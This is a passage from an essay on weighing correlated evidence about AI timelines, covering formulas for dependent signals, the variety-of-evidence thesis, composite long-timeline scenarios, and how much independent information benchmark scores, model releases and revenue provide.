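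Evidence is even harder to weigh when someone else has already combined it. Pilditch and colleagues imagine hearing only from Danny, who has spoken to both Alex and Jessie. Danny predicts a storm 70% of the time if both friends did, 50% if only one did and 30% if neither did. His prediction then has the same value whether or not the friends heard the same forecast. Pilditch and colleagues attribute this to having given Danny the same table of responses in both cases. But the result also depends on the numbers they chose, because each friend who predicts a storm raises the chance that Danny will by the same 20 percentage points. If Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, his prediction would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 with separate forecasts and 3.25 with a shared one. Their wider point still holds, since the value of Danny's prediction depends on how he combines his friends'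 reports, and we can't derive that from probability theory. Anyone who updates on another forecaster's AI timeline has the same problem.

### Thirty equally correlated signals

For one simple kind of evidence, an exact formula shows how much dependence reduces the total. Suppose each development yields a score $x_i$, such as the amount by which a result beat expectations. Each score is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 under L and $d$ under S. Under either hypothesis, any two scores have correlation $r$.

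The log-likelihood ratio of one score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities, which simplifies to $d x_i - d^2/2$. If the scores were independent, the total would be the sum of these terms (the naive sum).

When the scores are correlated, all the evidence is in their average, $\bar{x}$. A change from L to S raises every score by the same amount, so the differences between scores have the same distribution under both hypotheses, and with equal correlations they are also independent of the average. The average has a mean of 0 or $d$. Its variance comes from $n$ variances of 1 and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r$:

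$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{n + n(n-1)r}{n^2} = \frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

A normal signal with variance $v$ has a log-likelihood ratio of $(d\bar{x} - d^2/2)/v$. Substituting the variance of the average gives

$$\frac{n\,(d\bar{x} - d^2/2)}{1 + (n-1)r} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d x_i - d^2/2)}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

The naive sum adds the natural logs of the developments' likelihood ratios as if the developments were independent. If each pair has correlation $r$, the correct total for $n$ developments is the naive sum divided by $1 + (n-1)r$. For thirty developments with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each, the naive sum is 2.86.

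| Correlation given either hypothesis | Number of independent developments that thirty are worth | Factor on the odds | Probability, from 20% | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 17.4 | 81% | no limit |
| 0.01 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 70% | 100 |
| 0.05 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 45% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 2.1 | 34% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 28% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 23% | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 22% | 1 |

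A correlation of 0.1 means that, once the hypothesis is fixed, causes common to all the developments account for only a tenth of the variation in each score, which is too little to detect reliably in a record of thirty events. Yet it cuts the factor from 17 to 2.1. Keeping even half of the original factor requires a correlation of about 0.01 or less. The argument's third premise, that AI developments are close enough to independent for the product to be roughly right, is therefore much harder to satisfy than it sounds.

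Collecting more developments doesn't remove the noise they share. Averaging removes only the noise particular to each one, so three hundred developments with a correlation of 0.1 between them are worth fewer than ten independent ones. A more varied collection helps. If thirty developments fall into three groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between groups, they are worth 5.5 independent ones, compared with 1.9 if the correlation were 0.5 throughout. The correlation between actual AI developments has to be estimated from evidence.

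The same division applies when the naive sum is negative. Someone who becomes pessimistic about AI progress after a series of disappointing releases may also be counting one cause many times.

The formula is exact only when the scores are normal, with the same variance, the same shift between hypotheses and the same correlation for every pair, under both S and L. For other kinds of evidence it is a rule of thumb, and its result can be too high or too low. In the example of companies training for benchmarks, the correlation between two broken records is 0.50 under S and 0.64 under L. The formula would give a ratio of about 1.13 for the pair, but the true ratio was 1.04. If $r$ isn't negative, the formula can't give a total below the value of a single development, but in this example the second record reduced the total below the value of the first record alone.

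### Developments that are stronger together

Dependence can also make the product too small. Suppose one development is that a company's new model scores higher than the last, and another is that it costs less to run. Each has a 55% chance under S and a 50% chance under L. But under L, companies usually have to choose between quality and cost, so both happen only 20% of the time. Under S, both happen 30% of the time, almost exactly what independence would give.

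Considered separately, each development has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so the naive product is 1.21. The correct ratio for both is 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. The naive product is too low mainly because it ignores how unusual the combination is under the long-timeline hypothesis. A better model that isn't cheaper has a 25% chance under S and a 30% chance under L, so it slightly favours long timelines, although learning only that the model is better favours short ones.

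A second measurement can help even if it is unrelated to timelines. Suppose an AI system scores well on a new test, and much of the variation in such scores comes from how closely the training data resembled the questions. Scores on an old test with published answers might depend on the same resemblance but on nothing related to timelines. If the system did no better than usual on the old test, resemblance is a less likely explanation for its high score on the new one, so that score is stronger evidence about timelines. In the normal model, adding an uninformative signal whose noise has a correlation of 0.8 with the noise in an informative signal multiplies the expected log-likelihood ratio by 2.8.

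The number of dependent reports a person has heard can also matter. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) describes two experts investigating whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The starting probability of sabotage is 50%, and each expert is wrong 20% of the time when working alone. In the dependent case, one expert reads the other's report before writing her own. The paper assumes that this halves her error rate if the other expert was right and doubles it if he was wrong.

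| Reports heard | Independent experts | Bailey has read the other report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey says sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Both say sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Bailey says sabotage, the other expert says not | 50% | 60% |

If only Bailey's report is available, it is more useful if she has read her colleague's, because his work has made her more accurate. Her disagreement is also stronger evidence if she saw his conclusion and rejected it. Independence gives the stronger result only when the two agree. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that how an expert's error rates should change is an open question, and the advantage of having read the other report depends on the answer. Still, the pattern is a reason not to discard dependent evidence altogether. An evaluator who has studied a company's own test results may be a better single source than one who hasn't, but her agreement with the company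 adds less.

### Whether varied evidence is stronger

The usual advice for avoiding repeats is to look for different kinds of evidence. The principle behind this advice, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things equal. Bovens and Hartmann showed that the thesis has exceptions, and much of the later work concerns which assumptions produce them.

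Their simplest comparison is between two positive reports from one instrument and one positive report from each of two independent instruments. Write $r$ now for the probability that an instrument is reliable, and $a$ for the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report. Two instruments are better if

$$1 - 2(1-a)(1-r) > 0$$

Two positive reports from one instrument can therefore be stronger evidence than one each from two independent instruments only if both $r$ and $a$ are below one half. Suppose both are 0.2, and the hypothesis makes a single prediction that comes true exactly when the hypothesis is true. One positive report has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. A second from an independent instrument brings the total to about 5.1, but a second from the same instrument brings it to 7.25. An instrument that reports at random would be unlikely to give two positives in a row, so the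 repetition is evidence that it works.

That explanation requires unreliable instruments to behave randomly. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assumed instead that an unreliable source is biased and always gives the same answer. With the same numbers, a second report from the same source then adds nothing and the total stays at 2.25, while two independent sources still give 5.1. In this model, two independent sources always give a larger total than one source does.

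Claveau's assumption seems closer to the problem with AI benchmarks. If a model has memorised the answers to a test, it will score high every time, and its successors may well do the same for the same reason. Thirty high scores don't make the test any more trustworthy. A test with noisy grading is more like Bovens and Hartmann's random instrument, so consistent results on it are some evidence that it is reliable.

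Variety can also mean testing different predictions of a hypothesis. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier kept the biased sources and compared both kinds of variety. Independent sources always gave more support than a shared source, but testing different predictions sometimes gave no more support than testing a single one, even when the sources were probably reliable. For example, suppose a source has a 90% chance of being reliable and is otherwise equally likely to have a positive or a negative bias. Each prediction comes true 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Two positive reports from this source about the same prediction have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.64. Two about different predictions have a ratio of 1.46, because two unlikely successes make a positive bias a more plausible explanation. Claveau and Grenier conclude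 that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), Osimani and Landes dropped the assumption that reliable sources are perfect. Their reliable sources sometimes make mistakes, and their unreliable ones lean towards positive reports without always giving them, as research might when a sponsor wants a particular result. One source can still be better than two, so the exceptions don't depend on Bovens and Hartmann's idealised assumption that a source is either perfectly accurate or purely random.

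Claveau also considered sources that are only partly independent. He found cases in which making two sources slightly more independent reduced their combined support, though only if each source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes (2020) argues in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that these cases come from an inconsistent way of measuring partial independence and disappear with a simpler measure. His correction doesn't remove the exceptions that arise when one source is compared with two fully independent ones. It also concerns only the independence of sources, so it doesn't affect Claveau and Grenier's examples with different predictions.

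Trust in the evidence may depend on the hypothesis. People who expect transformative AI soon may also be more inclined to think that benchmarks measure real ability. Bovens and Hartmann analyse a similar case, in which the theory that supports an instrument is more likely to be true if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the instrument has an 80% chance of being reliable if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report half the time. A positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the instrument had the same overall reliability but was independent of the hypothesis, the ratio would be 1.9 for someone who starts at 20% and 5.25 for someone who starts at 80%. The connection makes the report slightly stronger evidence for the sceptic and much weaker evidence for the person who already thought the hypothesis likely.

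## Long-timeline hypotheses that predict the same developments

People hold long timelines for different reasons. Some expect AI progress to stop soon. Others expect models to keep improving every few months, but think the last steps to transformative AI will take decades. A new model that beats the last one should surprise the first group but not the second. The long-timeline hypothesis is therefore composite, made up of several scenarios under which the same development has different probabilities.

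The long-timeline hypothesis includes some scenarios that predict the same developments as short timelines. Each success makes those scenarios more probable relative to other long-timeline scenarios, so further successes become more likely under long timelines, even if developments are independent within each scenario. Later successes are therefore weaker evidence for short timelines than the first.

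### Thirty hits with two long-timeline scenarios

In case B, a hit had a 99% chance if timelines were short and a 90% chance if they were long. Suppose the 90% is the average of two equally likely long-timeline scenarios. In the first, progress continues but the last obstacles are hard, and each hit has a 99% chance, as it does if timelines are short. In the second, progress may stall at any release, and each hit has an 81% chance.

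The first hit still has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, but it also raises the hard-obstacles scenario's share of the long-timeline hypothesis's probability from 50% to 55%. The chance of a second hit if timelines are long therefore rises to 90.9%, which gives the second hit a ratio of 1.089. The ratio falls to 1.026 by the tenth hit and 1.0005 by the thirtieth.

| Hits in a row | Short timelines | Long, hard last obstacles | Long, progress may stall | Actual factor on the odds | Factor from multiplying 1.1 |
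|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 21.6% | 43.1% | 35.3% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 26.8% | 53.6% | 19.6% | 1.46 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 30.6% | 61.2% | 8.2% | 1.76 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 32.9% | 65.9% | 1.2% | 1.96 | 6.73 |
| 30 | 33.3% | 66.6% | 0.2% | 2.00 | 17.4 |

Thirty hits multiply the odds of short timelines by about 2 instead of 17, and the probability rises from 20% to 33% instead of 81%. More hits would hardly raise it further, because the hard-obstacles scenario predicts every hit as well as short timelines do. That scenario starts out twice as likely as short timelines and stays twice as likely no matter how many hits there are.

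The ceiling follows from the formula for the total ratio. Let $w$ be the share of the long-timeline hypothesis that predicts the whole record $E$ as well as the short-timeline hypothesis does, and let $L_2$ be the rest. Then

$$\frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid L)} = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{w\,P(E \mid S) + (1-w)\,P(E \mid L_2)} \le \frac{1}{w}$$

The second term in the denominator can't be negative, so the total can't exceed $1/w$. If $w$ is a quarter, no number of hits can multiply the odds by more than 4, or raise a probability of 20% above 50%. Multiplying thirty ratios of 1.1 gives a factor of about 17, which is possible only if $w$ is below about 6%. A forecaster who wants to multiply them therefore has to believe that hardly any plausible long-timeline view predicted steady progress.

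The ceiling holds only if the two hypotheses predict the record equally well, and small differences add up. If the hard-obstacles scenario gives each hit a 97% chance instead of 99%, thirty hits multiply the odds by 3.7 and bring the probability to 48%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a successful model release to within two percentage points, so the ceiling is more useful as a reason to distrust a large product than as a way to calculate the right one.

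A miss also changes the forecast less after a long run of hits. At the start, one miss would cut the probability of short timelines from 20% to 2.4%, as before, but after thirty hits it would cut it only from 33.3% to 32.3%, because the stalling scenario is by then so unlikely that the miss looks like bad luck. At that point, release news provides little information in either direction, and a forecaster who wants to learn more needs evidence on which the two remaining hypotheses make different predictions.

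### Refuting one kind of sceptic

The thirty hits multiply the odds of short timelines relative to the stalling scenario by about 400, which is overwhelming evidence against a stall. But of the almost 40 percentage points the stalling scenario loses, only about 13 go to short timelines. About 27 go to the other long-timeline scenario.

Something like this has happened to real sceptics. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Rob Wiblin (2026) recalled that people had repeatedly predicted that AI was about to hit a wall, and that it never did. In an earlier episode for his employer, 80,000 Hours (2026), he said it was commonly believed in the media and universities that GPT-5 was a failure and showed that progress had more or less stopped. He thought this was plainly wrong, partly because the best models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks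 had risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) held a long-timeline view that those scores don't refute. He thought models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predicted. On that view, benchmark records barely help distinguish short timelines from long ones, and customer spending is much better evidence. Revenue in 2026 therefore counted against his view. By May, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, and Wiblin called the argument that AI is useless effectively dead.

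### Wiblin's four reasons

After reviewing the year's evidence, Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year, but he gave four reasons why AGI might still be far off. All four are compatible with rapid improvement in the models, and they overlap, so a forecaster can't add up their probabilities to get $w$.

Nobody knows how broad a range of skills AI needs before it can do AI research without people. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the code it merged, and that each employee shipped eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Someone who thinks automation requires nearly all of a researcher's skills would have expected this, because coding is the easiest part to automate. They would also have expected research to speed up much less than coding. Anthropic's internal capability index jumped with the release of Mythos Preview, a very large model, then returned to its earlier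 rate of growth over the next two months, even though staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin cautioned that this was only two data points.

The evidence to look for is capabilities accelerating along with code output, with no unusually large training run to explain it. Better research judgment from AI would also count. In cases Anthropic selected where its researchers thought they had taken a wrong direction, Mythos proposed a better one 64% of the time, compared with only 20% where they thought they had chosen well. AI might speed up research a lot even if its judgment doesn't improve much. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers without great taste would make a large difference.

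Current models may also lack some crucial capability that existing methods can't easily produce, such as learning from a few examples or having original insights. The most impressive mathematical result Wiblin discussed fits this view. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, but by working methodically through the possible approaches with ingredients already in the literature. Wiblin would change his mind if models began to have sudden insights that recast a whole problem, since nobody trains them directly to do that.

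One version of this view has already failed. In October 2025, many in the industry believed that AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable or learned continually from experience, as people do. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, though Wiblin could see no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. This rules out the claim that useful agents needed continual learning, but it is compatible with Patel's view that AGI needs it.

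A missing capability doesn't imply a long wait. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that what matters is how much of a new paradigm AGI needs. It lists landmarks on the way to current models, including neural networks in the 1950s, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason step by step in 2024. If the missing piece is no bigger than step-by-step reasoning, it could arrive within a few years. Patel expects human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. Only the cases where the missing piece takes a long time count toward $w$.

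Wiblin's third reason concerns how companies train models. They have a model attempt a problem many times, check the answers automatically, and reinforce whatever worked. This suits coding and mathematics. If it does little for work that no program can check, AI should become superhuman at coding while staying mediocre at running a business, and the record up to July 2026 looked much like that. Greenblatt estimated that the software tasks AI could complete half the time were about 20 times longer when they were easy to check and needed few new ideas than when they were METR's usual tasks. He had expected them to be about 4 times longer. An AI managing a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and ran its bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

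Wiblin would take it as a very big sign that AGI was close if the café and a similar shop in San Francisco began to compete successfully with human managers. Their success would count against weak spillover only if nobody had trained the models to run shops. Similarly, in his January episode, he thought that if agents worked, it would be because Anthropic had trained them on agentic tasks, not because skill at reasoning had spread by itself. He also knew of no test that could show whether the gap between tidy and messy work was narrowing. This makes the scenario hard to refute, which is also a weakness.

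The shortage of computing power could hold back progress even after AI replaces every researcher, because the AIs would still need chips for their experiments. Wiblin thought the overall pace might only double, though it might also increase tenfold or more. He cited a researcher who could now do in an afternoon what had taken a year of his doctorate a decade ago, while the field as a whole advanced at about the same pace. By around 2030, AI will also use such a large share of the world's chips that companies can no longer grow by taking chips from other industries.

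This last scenario fits the chip shortage of 2026, when the price of renting an AI chip first sold in 2022 rose 50% in about half a year. The scenario didn't predict slow progress in 2026, so a good year for new models is hardly evidence against it. If an AI company's research became many times faster without more chips, that would be strong evidence against it.

For news about releases and benchmarks, then, $w$ might well be large. But the ceiling applies only to a particular record. A profitable café or a sudden acceleration at Anthropic would have very different probabilities under short timelines and these scenarios, so a few such developments could justify a larger update than thirty benchmark records.

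### What it costs to adjust a scenario afterwards

Someone with a short timeline might reply that the hard-obstacles scenario has an unfair advantage. If its supporters could say after every release that they had expected it and that the real obstacle comes next, no record could ever count against them.

A hypothesis that progress will stall at some unspecified time becomes less likely, relative to a short-timeline hypothesis, as releases pass without a stall. Suppose a sceptic thinks progress is equally likely to stall at any one of the next thirty releases or only after them. Just one of these 31 possibilities predicts progress at all thirty releases, so the sceptic's hypothesis gave that run a probability of about 3%. The short-timeline hypothesis gave it 74%, so the run shifts the odds between the two hypotheses towards short timelines by a factor of 23.

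The sceptic may now want to defend only the version in which the stall comes later. That version predicted the run perfectly, but it had only 1/31 of the scenario's initial probability, so the factor of 23 remains. A vaguer scenario, in which a hit and a miss are equally likely at every release, does even worse because it gives thirty hits a probability of about one in a billion. A flexible scenario therefore loses probability through either a lower prior or less definite predictions, and switching between them doesn't avoid the loss.

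In the example with two scenarios, the answer therefore depends on how much probability the hard-obstacles scenario had before the first release. If it had half of the long-timeline hypothesis's probability, the probability of short timelines after thirty hits is 33%. If it had only 5%, and seemed to have half only in hindsight, the factor is about 19 and the probability of short timelines should be 83%.

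Long-timeline forecasts written before the record existed are helpful here. Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. Erdil expected revenue growth to slow, and said he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept at least doubling every year for the next eight years. He also expected AI systems to become slower and more expensive as they took on longer and more varied tasks.

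Both shorter-term expectations look worse after 2026. Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown at an annualised rate of 700% over the previous six months. He also cites a Redwood analysis of METR's tasks in which AI's costs stayed at about 3% of a human's as the tasks got longer. Erdil's forecast therefore loses some weight relative to a short-timeline view that expected fast growth, though one year of evidence can't settle an eight-year forecast. The other half of his case has lost much less. He argued in April 2025 that real research jobs are messier than coding tests, and that AI research needs computing power and data as well as thinking, so he didn't invent these claims to explain away the models of 2026.

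Patel defends some moving of the goalposts. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, and he concluded that jobs involve more than he had realised. This is a legitimate update, because if an AI system passes a test without transforming the economy, anyone who thought that test was the last obstacle was wrong.

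But Patel also expects to move the goalposts again. He predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he would still be saying AGI needed "X, Y, and Z". The revenue forecast is clear enough to check. In July 2026, Wiblin thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track to reach a combined annual revenue rate of over $200 billion by the end of that year. Patel's forecast allows for that, but it deserves less credit than a forecast for 2026 would have because it spread the probability over several years. His prediction of further obstacles deserves no credit until he says what they are.

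Max H warns in *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* that theories which only explain the past can suffer from overfitting and hindsight. He thinks this is often not a problem for theories of AI progress, because people can't even agree on what has happened. That disagreement seems to make the problem worse, since people can then fit a flexible theory to whichever version of the past suits it.

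### Losing evidence against a claim

In March 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who works on AI governance for the US government, wrote a short statement in a personal capacity, which Wiblin quotes. He mainly argued that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". He added that people were "flying blind" and that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

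A forecaster can lose evidence against a claim without gaining evidence for it. Suppose that everything else a forecaster knows supports a 20% chance of transformative AI within four years. At first, the best models can manage only tasks that take a person a few minutes. If models this weak are one-tenth as likely when transformative AI is that close as when it is not, the probability is 2.4%. Later, the models can do tasks that take a person a day, which the forecaster thinks is about equally likely either way. The earlier reason for doubt no longer applies, so the probability returns to 20%.

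That is a tenfold increase in the odds and well worth reporting, but it only returns the forecaster to the 20% that the other evidence supported. To go higher, they need a development that was more likely if transformative AI was close than if it wasn't. Treating the lost indicator as positive evidence as well would count the same change twice.

Christiano also reported some positive evidence, writing that the world was around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2021. This presumably means that AI had advanced faster than in about 90% of the futures he then considered likely. Such a surprise can directly favour short timelines if transformative AI was far away in most of the slower futures.

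METR's chart of task lengths is an example of the lost indicator. For years it showed that models were far from doing long projects. By mid-2026, Wiblin says, the best models had effectively reached the top of METR's scale, so the chart could no longer show that they fell short. It also couldn't show how close they were to automating research, because its tasks are mostly well-specified software work. Wiblin agreed with Christiano and found the situation frightening, but he still saw a very real chance that the transition to AGI would last until the mid-2030s.

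## How independent recent AI developments have been

Many recent AI developments overlap as evidence, so counting each one separately greatly overstates how much independent evidence there is. A single model's scores on different benchmarks overlap most, and results from successive models at one company overlap nearly as much. Progress at rival companies is also correlated, because they use the same chips and copy each other's methods. Revenue, research speed-ups and trials of AI in real workplaces provide more new information, though several of these also share a single cause.

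### Many scores from one model

Companies usually announce a model with a long table of benchmark results. Google, for example, reported that Gemini 3 had the best score on nineteen benchmarks. Researchers use principal component analysis to measure how closely such scores rise and fall together. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In practice, it accounts for half or more of the variation, compared with the roughly one tenth expected if ten benchmarks measured ten unrelated abilities.

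Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. Across twelve benchmarks, the first component explained 79% of the variation between 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation between 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both took their scores from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had used independent data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, instead collected scores from technical reports and outside evaluations, and found a figure of 90% for a set of five older benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found the lowest figure for a large set of tests, about half, using the data behind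 Epoch's own index of 39 benchmarks.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | drawn from an index of 39 | about 50% |

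Epoch's data includes video, computer use and a factory-building game, which probably explains part of the gap. Epoch also had to estimate many missing scores. Krakauer's 64% might mean that models became more specialised once companies began training them to reason step by step, but four models are too few to establish that.

Some of this overlap arises because models improve over time. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, so almost any two benchmarks will rank them alike. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own comparison. The median rank correlation between benchmarks there was 0.73, and correlations were nearly as high between different subjects as within one. A forecaster already expects newer models to be better, so how much separate evidence the benchmarks provide depends on whether a model that beats expectations on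 one tends to beat them on the others too.

Zhu tested this by removing from each score the part that a model's release date predicts. In a three-factor analysis, the leading factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is imprecise and the data are compatible with no fall. Zhu also cites an analysis of an older leaderboard, where adjusting scores for model size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

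Under the formula for equally correlated signals, ten scores with a correlation of 0.48 provide as much evidence as about 1.9 independent ones. If each score has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the ten together multiply the odds of short timelines by 1.2, compared with 2.6 if they were independent. The formula is only a rule of thumb here, but at any plausible correlation, ten scores from one model provide far less evidence than ten developments.

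Benchmarks that imitate paid work don't escape the problem. Four of Zhu's twelve are of this kind, including GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 professions. By the rule that Zhu had fixed in advance, they formed no factor of their own. A plain average of the other eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in a model's score on one of the four, and a prediction based on three factors managed 81%. So these tests do contain something that a single average misses, but not much. (The other eleven included the remaining three work-like benchmarks, so the test was not as severe as it could have been.)

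Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. There may be one underlying ability, so a company that improves it gets a model that is better at everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and companies may pay to improve all of them at once because customers want them all. Under the first explanation, a better mathematics score is some evidence that a model is also better at work nobody has tested, such as managing a café, but under the second it is hardly any evidence.

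Combining benchmark scores into an index doesn't create independent evidence. Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures, including its capabilities index, the task lengths in METR's chart and a mathematics index. The capabilities and mathematics indexes both include FrontierMath.

Epoch's index and METR's chart both show faster progress from 2024, and people tend to treat each as confirming the other. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that both may reflect a common measurement artefact, because people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Epoch's index has to assume that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape as models improve. If that is wrong, the index can still show which model is better but not by how much, and claims about acceleration depend on the size of the difference. Lewis's argument shows only that the acceleration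 could be an artefact, but that is a good reason to treat the two charts as less than two independent pieces of evidence.

### Successive models from one company

Successive models from the same company often share their most expensive stage of training. Anthropic spent two months improving Mythos Preview and then announced the result as Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July 2026. A list of releases would include each of these models as a separate entry.

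Models from one company also have similar strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component in its data, associated with high scores on tests of computer use and low scores on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, released over about a year, so Epoch calls it "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

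Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index give a rough idea of how little new information a successor adds. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and a straight line fitted to the thirteen reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026 comes within about two points of every one. Anthropic released seven versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and July 2026, and all seven fall below that line, as expected of models that set no record. Each version scored within about two points of what it would have scored at its predecessor's distance from the line, and the index isn't much more precise than that. Anyone who knew the trend and the last Opus model's score could therefore have guessed the next one's fairly well.

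Release schedules can therefore make the evidence look stronger or weaker than it is. Lewis imagines that Anthropic has a far better model ready for January 2027. It could release the model in one step or through a hundred small upgrades leading up to it. AI would be equally capable in January either way, but someone who counted each release as a hit would count one hit in the first case and a hundred in the second.

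### Releases that stay on the trend

A model that matches the trend is evidence only that the trend has continued. Suppose the short-timeline hypothesis predicts a continued rise of 14 points a year on Epoch's index. Under the long-timeline hypothesis, there is a 50% chance of the same rise and a 50% chance of a return to 6 points a year, the pace Epoch found for models that don't reason step by step. After six months, the two paths are four points apart, while record models have typically landed within about a point of the trend line. A record model on the faster path would therefore nearly rule out the slowdown, giving a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favor of short timelines. If a rival released another model on the same path a week later, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.004.

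A forecaster should count the first of those models as evidence, or more exactly the six months of continued progress. The second is as impressive and may get as much press, but it adds no new evidence because the first had already shown that progress was continuing. If the long-timeline hypothesis had always implied that the trend would continue, even the first model would be no reason to update.

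Releases that depart from the trend are more informative, and Wiblin weighs the developments of 2026 accordingly. METR's task lengths kept doubling every four months, which he calls impressive, but he gave this no weight because he had expected it. He gave some weight to Mythos Preview, whose score on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index was about three months ahead of the trend.

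### Rival companies

Between 5 and 19 February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google released five notable models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five scored between 152 and 156 on Epoch AI's index, a range equal to about three and a half months of progress. Only GPT-5.3 Codex beat the record set in December. It did so by 1.2 points, while the trend had predicted a rise of about 2 points in the eight weeks since then. The five releases therefore amount to a single observation, slightly below the trend.

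Rivals make progress at similar times partly because they copy each other's methods. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason step by step, scored 142.7 in December 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek's score rose from 133.1 to 139.7 in under four weeks when it released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Anthropic reached 141.8 in February and Google 144.6 in March. These four successes were mostly evidence of one discovery, so a forecaster who counted them as four separate developments would have overcounted. The later three also showed that the method worked outside OpenAI and was easy to copy.

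AI companies also depend on the same supplies. Krakauer notes that they train on overlapping collections of internet text and tune their models towards the same known benchmarks. According to Wiblin, the number of machines that can print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. If the supply of those machines were disrupted, every AI company would suffer at once, and a forecaster would see several disappointing releases with the same cause.

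This doesn't mean that rival models are interchangeable. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) describes seven models from different providers that rated the same texts for various qualities. One common component explained 85% of the variation in their ratings of sentiment, but only 60% on average across all the qualities, so the models often disagreed. The analysis, however, measures agreement between answers, not ability, and two models that give different answers can still depend on the same supply of chips.

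A rival's release would count as a separate development if the rival had reached the same result by a separate route. If a company matched the leaders with a different method and much less computing power, that would be new evidence about how hard AI progress is.

### Revenue, research speed-ups and field trials

Revenue is valuable evidence because it can diverge from benchmark results. A model might get excellent scores but find no buyers, or sell only at a loss. Wiblin reports that neither happened to Anthropic, whose margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, while its revenue grew faster than almost anyone had expected.

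Still, that revenue followed the arrival of useful coding agents. Tens of thousands of programmers began praising Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and Anthropic's revenue and the price of renting chips surged over the following months. Someone who had already updated on the agents should have expected at least some of the revenue. Surveys of how many companies use AI overlap with revenue even more, because a company that starts paying for a model adds to both. Surveys can still show whether the money comes from many customers or a few large ones.

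Anthropic's reports about its own research also overlap with its releases. Wiblin says that Claude's success rate on harder, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months, and that most of the increase probably came from the switch to Mythos. A forecaster who counts both the release of Mythos and this improvement is counting much of the same progress twice. Other evidence in the report is weaker. For example, Anthropic's staff judged Claude's code to be as good as their own, but Wiblin notes that people have tended to overestimate how much AI helps them.

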